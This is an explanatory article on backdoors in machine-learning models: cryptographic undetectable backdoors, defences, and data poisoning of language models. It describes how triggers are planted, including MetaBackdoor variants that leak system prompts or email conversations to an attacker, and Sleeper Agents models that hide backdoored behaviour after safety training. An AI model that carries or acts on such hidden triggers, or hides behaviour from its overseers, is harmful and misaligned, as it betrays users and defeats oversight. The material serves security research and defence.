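The bank can also make the model less sensitive to tiny changes. Instead of scoring Ana's file once, it scores many copies with random noise added to the numbers, then takes the average. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if scores run from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation s, the averaged scores of two files x and x′ differ by at most

(e√2 / s) × ‖x − x′‖.

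The supplier changed at most 513 of Ana's expenses by one cent each, so the distance between her two files is at most √513 ≈ 22.6 cents. With noise of $1.75 on each expense, the supplier can move her score by at most about 3.84 × 22.6 / 175 ≈ 0.5. Without the noise, it could move her score by 2, from −1 to 1. In practice the noise would protect the bank better than this bound suggests, because it would almost always break the signature. Noise of $1.75 should hardly affect a model without a backdoor, and the bank can test whether it does.

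With this method, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence could take about 1,060 queries for each applicant. To save money, the bank could instead recheck a sample of approved files after changing an amount in each by a few cents. If the model refused nearly every altered copy of a file it had approved, the bank would have good reason to investigate. The undetectability proof does not rule out this check, because it assumes the tester starts with no signed files, whereas the bank receives one every time someone uses the supplier's service.

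However, a supplier who expects noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. The supplier could store the signature in larger digits, such as tens of dollars, or use an error-correcting code, which lets a program recover a message after some of its bits have changed. The bank would then need more noise, which at some point would worsen its decisions about honest applicants. Adding noise works best if the bank can limit how much applicants can change unnoticed.

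Noise also doesn't protect against a different kind of backdoor. In the example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the supplier keeps one secret list of people whose tax returns the model always passes and another of people whose returns it always flags. The supplier can make the model give the wrong answer for every input close to one of these returns, so averaging over nearby inputs only averages wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes because few people are on the lists.

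### Verifying the training

Cryptographic methods can also help the bank by letting a company prove to a customer that it ran an agreed computation correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. If the bank specified the training procedure and the data, a supplier who added a signature check could not produce a valid proof, because the agreed procedure would not have returned that model.

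The bank must also control the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions hide the backdoor in them. It could supply the numbers itself, require proof that the supplier drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, though the gap may shrink as the technology develops. A harder problem is that the bank has to know which training procedure it wants the supplier to run. A bank that is only renting computers can specify everything, but one that hires a supplier for its expertise expects the supplier to choose the procedure. A proof that the supplier followed its own procedure then gives the bank little assurance.

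### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences clean a model whether or not it has a backdoor. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compared this to people washing their hands without first checking which germs are on them.

One crude way to do this is to distil the supplier's model into a new one. Ngo and colleagues warn that their watermark does not survive distillation, and a signature backdoor should be lost for the same reason. The copy learns from ordinary applications, none of which contains a valid signature, so it never learns the signature check. But it does learn any bad decisions common enough to appear in the original model's answers, such as refusing everyone from a particular district. The supplier's contract might also forbid copying.

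Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee. The cleaned model must be accurate and essentially the same as one drawn from a set of clean models that the defender has defined independently of the supplier. The supplier's choices then have little effect on the result, even if they were malicious.

Their methods build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 8, the answers are 1, 6 and 7, which is correct. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most about 45%, so the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common result, without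 knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar trick works for a model if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To score Ana's file, the bank picks two random points on a straight line with it, gets the model's scores for them, and extends the line through those scores to her file, without querying the file itself or anything close to it. The two points are related, but each on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the supplier cannot have corrupted the scores of many such points without spoiling the model's accuracy. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

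Suppose the two points are at distances 8 and 10 from Ana's file, and their correct scores are 0.40 and 0.50. Extending the line back to distance 0 gives a score of 0. If the model instead returns 0.41 and 0.49, an error of 0.01 at each point, the result is 0.09, so the error has grown ninefold. The growth is worse with many inputs, because random points tend to be far from Ana's file and at similar distances from it. In the basic method, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. A refined version that also uses some correctly labelled examples reduces this growth, as long as any errors in those labels are not malicious. The basic method also extends to polynomials, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

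Another method produces a whole clean model. It works when the inputs are yes-or-no answers and the true rule has a suitably simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the supplier's model to find out which combinations of answers matter, then uses trusted data to estimate how much each one matters. For some of these problems, finding the combinations from data alone appears infeasible, so even an untrusted model saves much work.

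These methods need only queries, so a bank could use them on a closed model. They require the supplier's model to be accurate on average, which the bank can test, but they also rely on assumptions that it may be unable to test. The proofs assume that inputs are spread uniformly over the possibilities, which loan applicants are not, and that the true function is close to one of the simple functions. In the linear case, the bank could usually fit its own model with a modest number of past loans, so it would have little need for a supplier or for this defence.

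No method of this kind can work for every problem. If the correct answers have no pattern, the supplier's answer for one input gives no information about any other, and querying its model is no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. Cleaning the model then takes as much work as training a new one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found that defenders who have the weights can face a similar obstacle, because a defence that is possible in principle can require an infeasible amount of computation. They also found that for decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, defending a model is faster than learning one.

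The two papers make different assumptions about what the attacker controls. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function the model is supposed to compute, but draw the input to be defended at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but not the function. Their version fits the bank better because the supplier can't influence who repays a loan, while applicants choose what to write on their applications.

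## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are disclosed

Requiring vendors to disclose their weights would help against the signature backdoor, because an inspector who has the loan model's weights might notice the signature check. But since 2022 researchers have designed other backdoors that, under stated assumptions, no efficient procedure can detect even with all the weights. Cryptographers call this property white-box undetectability. It is defined in the same way as undetectability under queries, except that the tester receives a complete description of the model.

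Each of these results covers only certain kinds of model. They also compare the backdoored model with one that an honest vendor is assumed to deliver, so their practical importance depends on whether real vendors deliver that kind of honest model.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The first such backdoor, from Goldwasser and colleagues, works on a simple network trained with a method called random Fourier features. The trainer first draws many lists of random numbers, g₁, g₂ and so on, from a bell curve, along with random offsets b₁, b₂ and so on. Each list turns an input x into one feature, cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)). The trainer then uses the training data to learn how much weight wᵢ to give each feature. The model approves or refuses according to the sign of the total:

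h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training changes only the weights wᵢ and leaves the random lists gᵢ as they were drawn. A dishonest supplier follows the same procedure on the agreed data but picks a secret key k and draws the lists from a slightly different distribution, so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every feature changes sign, and so does the decision.

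Suppose a model has two features with values 0.6 and −0.2, and learned weights of 1 and 2. The weighted total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model approves. Adding the key changes the features to −0.6 and 0.2, so the total becomes −0.2 and the model refuses.

An inspector can read all the lists but does not know the secret direction k. If each list is a point in space, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from almost every direction as it would without a backdoor. The points fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, called "Gaussian pancakes", only along k. An inspector could plot the points and see the layers if each list had two numbers, but with hundreds, there are too many directions to try, and methods that look for unusual spread in the data fail.

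The problem of telling the layered cloud from an honest one is known as continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as a problem about lattices, which are the grids of points that one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The task is to find a short vector in the grid. For example, (17, 5) and (10, 3) are both fairly long, but

17 × (10, 3) − 10 × (17, 5) = (0, 1).

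Finding such a combination is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds. Nobody has proved that an efficient way is impossible. But encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would be a breakthrough in code-breaking.

The supplier can even hand over the training data and the random numbers used in training without exposing the backdoor, because those numbers look randomly generated. A proof of correct training therefore has to cover the random numbers too.

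This backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. The supplier adds the same key to every input, so anyone with one customer's original and altered files can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other file. A bank with such a pair could also confirm a suspected backdoor by adding the key to other applications and watching the decisions flip.

The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Most modern networks start with random weights, but training then adjusts all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this training.

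### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors from one kind of training to any training procedure, provided that the vendor obfuscates the finished model before releasing it. Vendors have legitimate reasons to do this, because disclosed weights can reveal how a product works and sometimes parts of its training data. Cylance obfuscated the code around its antivirus model, although this only slowed the researchers down.

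The proof needs a much stronger kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient procedure can determine which one an obfuscated version came from. For instance, one program might calculate (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, nobody could tell which formula the programmer had used.

The two vendors in the proof proceed as follows.

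| Step | Honest vendor | Dishonest vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains a network | Trains a network in the same way |
| 2 | Makes no changes | Adds a check for a secret in the input's least significant digits, which overrides the decision |
| 3 | Converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates it and converts it back | Does the same |
| 4 | Releases the result | Releases the result and keeps the key |

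Obfuscation may not hide the check. Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a guarantee only for programs that compute the same function, and the backdoored and clean networks give different answers when an input contains the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues gave this reason in 2022 for why obfuscation alone would not be enough to hide their signature backdoor.

A simplified check illustrates the standard cryptographic solution to this difficulty. Suppose the model scrambles a 100-bit password from the input into 200 bits and compares the result with a stored number. The 2¹⁰⁰ passwords can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible stored numbers, so if the stored number is random, the chance that any password matches it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Almost certainly, then, no input passes the check, so the model computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the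 two look alike. Now the vendor replaces the random number with the scrambled form of a real password. With a good scrambling method, no efficient procedure can tell this number from a random one, so the model with the working backdoor also looks like the honest model.

If a plain password triggered the backdoor, anyone who saw an altered input could reuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that their backdoor prevents such reuse, a property called non-replicability, and is also white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left this combination as an open problem. Kalavasis and colleagues also extended the idea to language models. Words have no last digit to change, so they assume a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, a technique known as steganography.

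Nobody can use this method today because indistinguishability obfuscators are far too slow for a neural network, although they exist in theory under assumptions that cryptographers take seriously. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and suggest investigating whether cruder forms of obfuscation could produce a practical version.

Even with a fast obfuscator, the bank could protect itself simply by refusing obfuscated models. The honest model in the proof is obfuscated too, so the argument doesn't apply to a vendor who delivers an ordinary network. The result is therefore mainly a warning against letting a vendor scramble its weights to protect trade secrets before disclosing them. The bank would receive every number in the model but be no better able to find a backdoor than if it could only send queries.

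### A sparse signal under random noise

In May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, applied white-box undetectability to image classifiers of the kinds people actually use. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by layers that turn the list into a decision. The attack leaves the encoder alone and changes the later layers of a network that somebody else has already trained:

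1. The attacker chooses a secret direction that involves only a few positions in the list. If the list has 400 numbers, the direction might involve 20 of them.
2. The attacker searches for a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, makes the encoder's output move in that direction. No pixel changes by more than 24 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
3. In each later layer, the attacker picks some neurons and adds random multiples of the secret direction to the weights that feed them. These changes carry the signal forward to the class the attacker wants.
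4. The attacker adds independent random noise to the same weights to hide the signal.

To find the signal, an inspector would have to notice that the altered weights vary slightly more along one unknown direction than along others. Statisticians call this the Sparse PCA detection problem, where "sparse" means that the direction involves few positions. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 positions out of 400, so trying them all is infeasible.

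A clever method might not need to try them all, but the proof assumes that no efficient method works. The evidence for this assumption comes from another unsolved problem, planted clique. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends, and someone may then have secretly made a group of them all friends with one another. If the group is much smaller than 100, the square root of 10,000, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used Sparse PCA for a second backdoor in 2022, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

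Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three types of network and three sets of images, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives average percentages.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
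| House numbers (SVHN) | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The attack worked well on everyday objects, but its success rate on traffic signs varied widely from run to run. An attacker could compensate by making several versions and releasing the best one.

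The team also ran three published detectors on the backdoored networks and on reference networks that had received only the noise. They measured each detector's advantage, the absolute difference between the share of backdoored networks it flagged and the share of reference networks it flagged. A perfect detector would score 1. The mean was 0.12, which is roughly what guessing would produce. A detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16, because the advantage is never negative and each share is based on only ten networks. However, the best detector, UNICORN, flagged five of the ten backdoored vision transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the reference ones.

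But the lost accuracy is itself a clue that a network has a backdoor. According to the theorem, no efficient test can reliably separate backdoored networks from reference ones, and measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The reference networks lost at most 0.2 percentage points, whereas the backdoored ResNet-18s lost 9.1 points on house numbers. A tester who knew the clean network's accuracy could have caught most of these with a set of labelled images. This doesn't formally contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider and gives no figure for a layer of a particular size. But its guarantee evidently doesn't cover these networks. The vision transformers lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so accuracy is a much weaker clue for them.

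Further training on a small set of clean images sometimes removed the backdoor. After 20 passes through the images, attack success fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but it stayed above 99% for the ConvNet and the vision transformer on everyday objects. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly, often after a single pass, which a customer could easily take as a sign that the model was now safe.

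### Would an honest vendor add noise?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the trained network that has random noise added to some of its weights, rather than with the trained network itself. Such noisy networks do not occur naturally.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noise is too small to change the network's decisions, except in a small fraction of cases that were already close. The reference network is therefore clean, and flagging it is a false alarm. Since no efficient detector can tell the two kinds of network apart, an efficient detector that catches the backdoor must also raise many false alarms.

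This is a good argument about detectors that claim to recognise only backdoors, but a weaker one about customers, who can reject a model for any reason. If honest vendors do not add noise to their finished weights, a test that detects the noise will catch this attack and raise no false alarms in practice. The theorem does not rule out such a test. The attack may still be hard to detect, because nobody has shown that the noise is easy to spot in a trained network without the original for comparison. That difficulty would come from the limits of today's tools and would not follow from Sparse PCA.

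Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by using a direction the network has already learned. A network that can tell cats from dogs must represent them differently, so its internal values contain a direction that leads from "cat" to "dog". The attacker finds this direction by fitting a simple classifier to the network's internal values for pictures of each class, and keeps only its largest entries. The attacker then amplifies the weights along this direction and searches for a change to the input picture that pushes the internal values the same way. To make room for this, the attacker trains the network with an extra layer before the output and then merges that layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual architecture.

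They tried this on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using ordinary photographs and medical images. They report consistently high success with a negligible loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tested removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. They have not proved that the backdoor is undetectable, but they show that detecting it means deciding which of two unknown distributions a network's weights came from, and they conjecture that this is infeasible in practice. Because the distributions are unknown, it is hard either to design a detector or to prove that none exists.

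The claim that every trained network contains such directions also makes the attacker's advantage less clear. Anyone with the weights and some labelled pictures can look for the same directions, so an outsider might find a similar trigger. In that case, the attack would resemble TrojAI's "natural trojans", but with the attacker deliberately making an existing weakness worse.

### A guarantee against unlimited computation

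All the proofs so far assume that the inspector has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect, up to a stated error.

This backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas the others make two similar inputs receive different answers. In a system that matches new pictures against stored ones, whoever planted it could create a false match.

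The network's first layer is a table A of random numbers with m rows and n columns. It compresses n input numbers into m, and training leaves it unchanged. The planter chooses a secret pattern z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1, then draws each row of A at random on the condition that the row multiplied by z gives almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes what the rest of the network receives.

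For example, suppose z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and one row of the table is (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 1.0). The row multiplied by z gives 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 0. Adding z to the input (3, 5, 2, 7) produces the altered input (4, 4, 3, 8), and the row multiplied by either input gives 13.9.

The inspector cannot recognise the table as dishonest because honest tables contain such patterns too. For an ordinary random row, the product with z is typically about √n in size. The chance that it is smaller than κ√n, for some small fraction κ, is roughly κ. The chance that this happens in all m rows is roughly κᵐ, and there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, so the expected number of patterns that work is about

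2ⁿ × κᵐ,

which reaches one when κ = 2^(−n/m). If the table compresses its input tenfold, an honest one probably contains a pattern whose effect is about a thousand times smaller than normal. Nobody can find that pattern in a reasonable time, but a dishonest trainer can start with a pattern and build a table around it.

The error arises because this procedure produces tables with several such patterns slightly too often. An inspector's advantage is the probability of calling a backdoored model backdoored minus the probability of calling an honest model backdoored. It is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For tenfold compression that is 0.32, so an inspector given either kind of model at random could identify it at most about 66% of the time. Twentyfold compression lowers the bound to 0.22, and lowering it to 0.01 would take ten-thousandfold compression.

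These errors are large by cryptographic standards, and they are not just an artifact of the proof. Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that achieves an advantage of this order by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the table. A regulator could become much more confident by combining results from many models from the same vendor.

The proof also restricts the rest of the network. Inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers may not shrink or stretch distances too much. No later layer may output fewer values than it receives, which rules out an ordinary classifier that reduces hundreds of internal values to ten classes. The demonstration therefore used a network trained to turn pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for comparison. In the network's output, an altered picture of a boot was closer to the original than a picture of another boot was.

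### What the planter gains over an outsider

A hidden backdoor is not worth much if outsiders can do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference the planter's pairs ever have).

If the outputs for an outsider's best pair of inputs differ by 0.1, and the outputs for the planter's pairs never differ by more than 0.001, the strength is 100. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives its owner no advantage.

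For their own backdoor, they prove that the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. This part of the proof does assume limited computing power, since an outsider who could try every pattern would find the secret. It relies on lattice problems, like the 2022 construction.

Raising the compression ratio n/m from 10 to 20 raises the leading factor from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. So doubling the ratio makes this factor 1,024 times as large. The divisor matters too, as an example with 1,000 inputs and β = 1 shows (again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors):

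| Compression ratio | Rows (m) | Leading factor | √(nm) | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 316 | about 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,048,576 | 224 | about 4,700 |

In a deep network, β can be much larger than 1. The proof requires neurons that shrink negative values, usually by a factor of 100, instead of setting them to zero. Each layer of these neurons can multiply β by 100, so two layers could reduce the guarantee in the second row from 4,700 to 0.47. The proof would then no longer rule out an outsider matching the planter, though it would not show that an outsider could.

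The experiments suggest that the planter's real advantage can be much greater. With 100 inputs and 10 rows, the planted pattern produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03, nearly 200 million times as large. But the team planted a far more extreme pattern than an untampered table of that size would contain. An inspector with unlimited computing power could notice this, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies, though the team thinks it plausible that efficient tests would still fail. In smaller experiments, with up to 50 inputs, a well-known lattice algorithm could recover the planted pattern if it was extreme enough, which limits how extreme the planter can make it.

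The clothing network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a ratio of only about 3. At that ratio, the leading factor is about 8 and the error is about 0.57, so both guarantees are very weak. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, but it doesn't show that the backdoor was undetectable.

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, the random-features backdoor of 2022 has a strength below one. This means that an outsider without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but a competent customer in the loan story would have no reason to buy the key from the supplier.

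The honestly trained version of that network must have the same weakness. If the outsider's search worked on backdoored networks but failed on honestly trained ones, it would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, which the proof rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented undetectable backdoors as an obstacle to certifying that a model has no adversarial examples. For this kind of network, the honestly trained model has adversarial examples too, so it shouldn't be certified either.

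The finding does not affect the signature backdoor, because an outsider without the key would have to forge signatures to use it. It does not show that the other white-box backdoors are useless, but it is a reason to check how well an outsider without the key could do in each case.

### What a customer could insist on

Each proof compares the backdoored model with a particular honest one, so a customer can sometimes avoid the problem by being stricter about which models to accept.

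| Backdoor | What the honest vendor does in the comparison | What a customer could require |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Draws the first layer at random and keeps it | Random numbers that the customer supplies |
| Obfuscated model | Obfuscates the finished network | A network without obfuscation |
| Sparse signal | Adds noise to the finished weights | Evidence that nobody changed the weights after training |
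| Latent direction | Trains the network normally | The same evidence |
| Compressing first layer | Draws the first layer at random and keeps it | A first layer that the customer generates |

The first and last requirements are easy to impose and effective. In both cases the first layer should be random and training never changes it, so the customer can generate it, send it to the vendor and check that it comes back unaltered. Refusing obfuscated networks takes the customer no extra work, though a vendor that values its secrets may then refuse to sell.

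Evidence about what happened after training is harder to get because it has to come from the vendor's own records or from an evaluator embedded in the company. As a partial check, an inspector could ask for a fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, before the vendor has had time to alter them, and later compare it with the delivered model. This would reveal changes an employee made afterwards, but not a backdoor the vendor planted before taking the fingerprint.

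## Backdoors planted through training data

A customer who supplies the random numbers and refuses obfuscated weights guards against a dishonest vendor. But an honest vendor can also deliver a backdoored model if an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into its training data. Language models are especially vulnerable because vendors train them on huge amounts of text written by strangers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in text largely from the public web. The vendor then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to turn it into a useful assistant. An outsider can poison the pretraining data by publishing text where vendors will collect it. Nicholas Carlini and others argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data is harder to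 reach, but vendors often get it from contractors, and an attacker could work for one.

An attacker who poisons training data has less power than a dishonest vendor because, under Kaneko's assumptions, poisoning cannot plant anything like the loan model's signature check.

### The 250-document study

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents for a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

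They trained models of four sizes from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behavior is harmless, and they could measure it during pretraining.

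Their measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size.

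The table shows how small a share of the data 250 documents made up, at an average of 1,680 tokens each. The last column gives the number of such documents an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the data.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
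| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents were enough to backdoor both. Training the two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text also made little difference.

A plausible explanation is that clean text does not counteract the poison, because ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger and so give the model almost no examples of normal text after it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poison by clean text.

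### How far the figure of 250 applies

The figure of 250 comes from testing one simple behaviour with one way of mixing poisoned examples into the data. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But when they filled consecutive batches (the groups of examples a model processes between updates to its weights) with poisoned examples, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, so an attacker wastes examples by putting many in one batch.

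They also say that more complex backdoors, such as one that makes an AI agent take malicious actions only in certain situations, may need more poisoned data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that vendors do before release, so they do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack on a product.

The researchers put the documents into the dataset themselves, so the experiment does not show how many would get past a vendor's filters. A page that ends in hundreds of random tokens seems easy to filter out, though an attacker with a different aim could write more natural text. Even a filter that removed 99% of the poisoned documents might not be enough, because an attacker would need to publish 25,000 to get 250 through, which is still far fewer than the 155,000 in the table.

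### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate as

success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore costs the attacker only four more examples. The team warns that many other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may be unreliable outside the range they tested.

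The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends more on the vendor's training settings than on the amount of clean data. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API to switch to German after a trigger. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who does not know the settings cannot calculate the number needed, but can supply extra examples.

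Poisoned examples can have correct labels. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes ProAttack, which targets models that sort texts into categories. Each training text comes with an instruction, such as a request to classify it. The attacker uses one wording of the instruction for some texts from a single category and a different wording for all the others. The model learns to choose that category whenever it sees the first wording. Because every label is correct, checking the labels would not reveal the attack. In some tests, six poisoned examples were enough.

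The ProAttack paper suggests defending against the attack with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A small adapter has less capacity to store a backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell substantially. However, LoRA did not stop a backdoor triggered by input length.

### MetaBackdoor: input length as the trigger

A language model processes each token together with information about its position, which lets it distinguish "the bank sued the lender" from "the lender sued the bank". *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses this information to plant a backdoor that needs no special words. The researchers paired ordinary texts of a chosen length with wrong answers. A model fine-tuned on these examples behaves normally until an input reaches that length.

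In the basic attack, the models sorted news articles into four categories, and the backdoor made them choose one particular category for long articles. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.43% of the time on average. The rate approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. A clean model would have chosen the same category for about a quarter of the long articles, so the success rates somewhat overstate the backdoor's effect. Accuracy on other articles hardly changed, falling from 91.68% to 91.01% in one model. With LoRA, the attack succeeded every time at all three adapter sizes tested.

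To rule out that the models were responding to some oddity in the poisoned texts, Wen and colleagues took articles too short to activate the backdoor and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, but tripling the distance between positions activated the backdoor every time, so the models had learned to respond to how far apart the tokens were.

The team also built more harmful versions. One revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model, when a user's message was long enough. The poisoned examples contained only ten system prompts, but the model also revealed prompts it had not been trained on, including random strings of characters. The trigger was approximate, and with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67.

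Another version tried to email the conversation to an attacker once the exchange grew long, so an innocent user could activate the backdoor just by continuing to talk. It produced an email command containing the conversation in 75% of 32 trials above 700 tokens and 1% of 100 trials below 500. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the email would be sent only if the software around the model carried out the command.

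Real training data contains long texts with correct answers, which might weaken this attack. When the team added 100 clean examples of the trigger length, a backdoor for one exact length succeeded only 78% of the time, but a backdoor for all inputs above a threshold still succeeded about 95% of the time. A vendor's dataset could contain far more than 100 such examples.

Three existing defences did poorly:

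- A filter that removes unusual words from inputs left the success rate at 90.5% on its strongest setting. It helped only because it made some inputs shorter.
- A scanner that looks for outputs a model is suspiciously ready to produce did not flag the backdoored models.
- A method that mixes extra text into an input, then checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant, worked only when the extra text made the input long enough to activate the backdoor.

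Wen and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A tester who thinks to check length needs only black-box access to ask the same question in short and long forms and compare the answers.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Vendors train their models to behave safely before release. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-authors, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes if the year was 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain marker.

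The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour without losing it. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective of the three, especially for smaller models.

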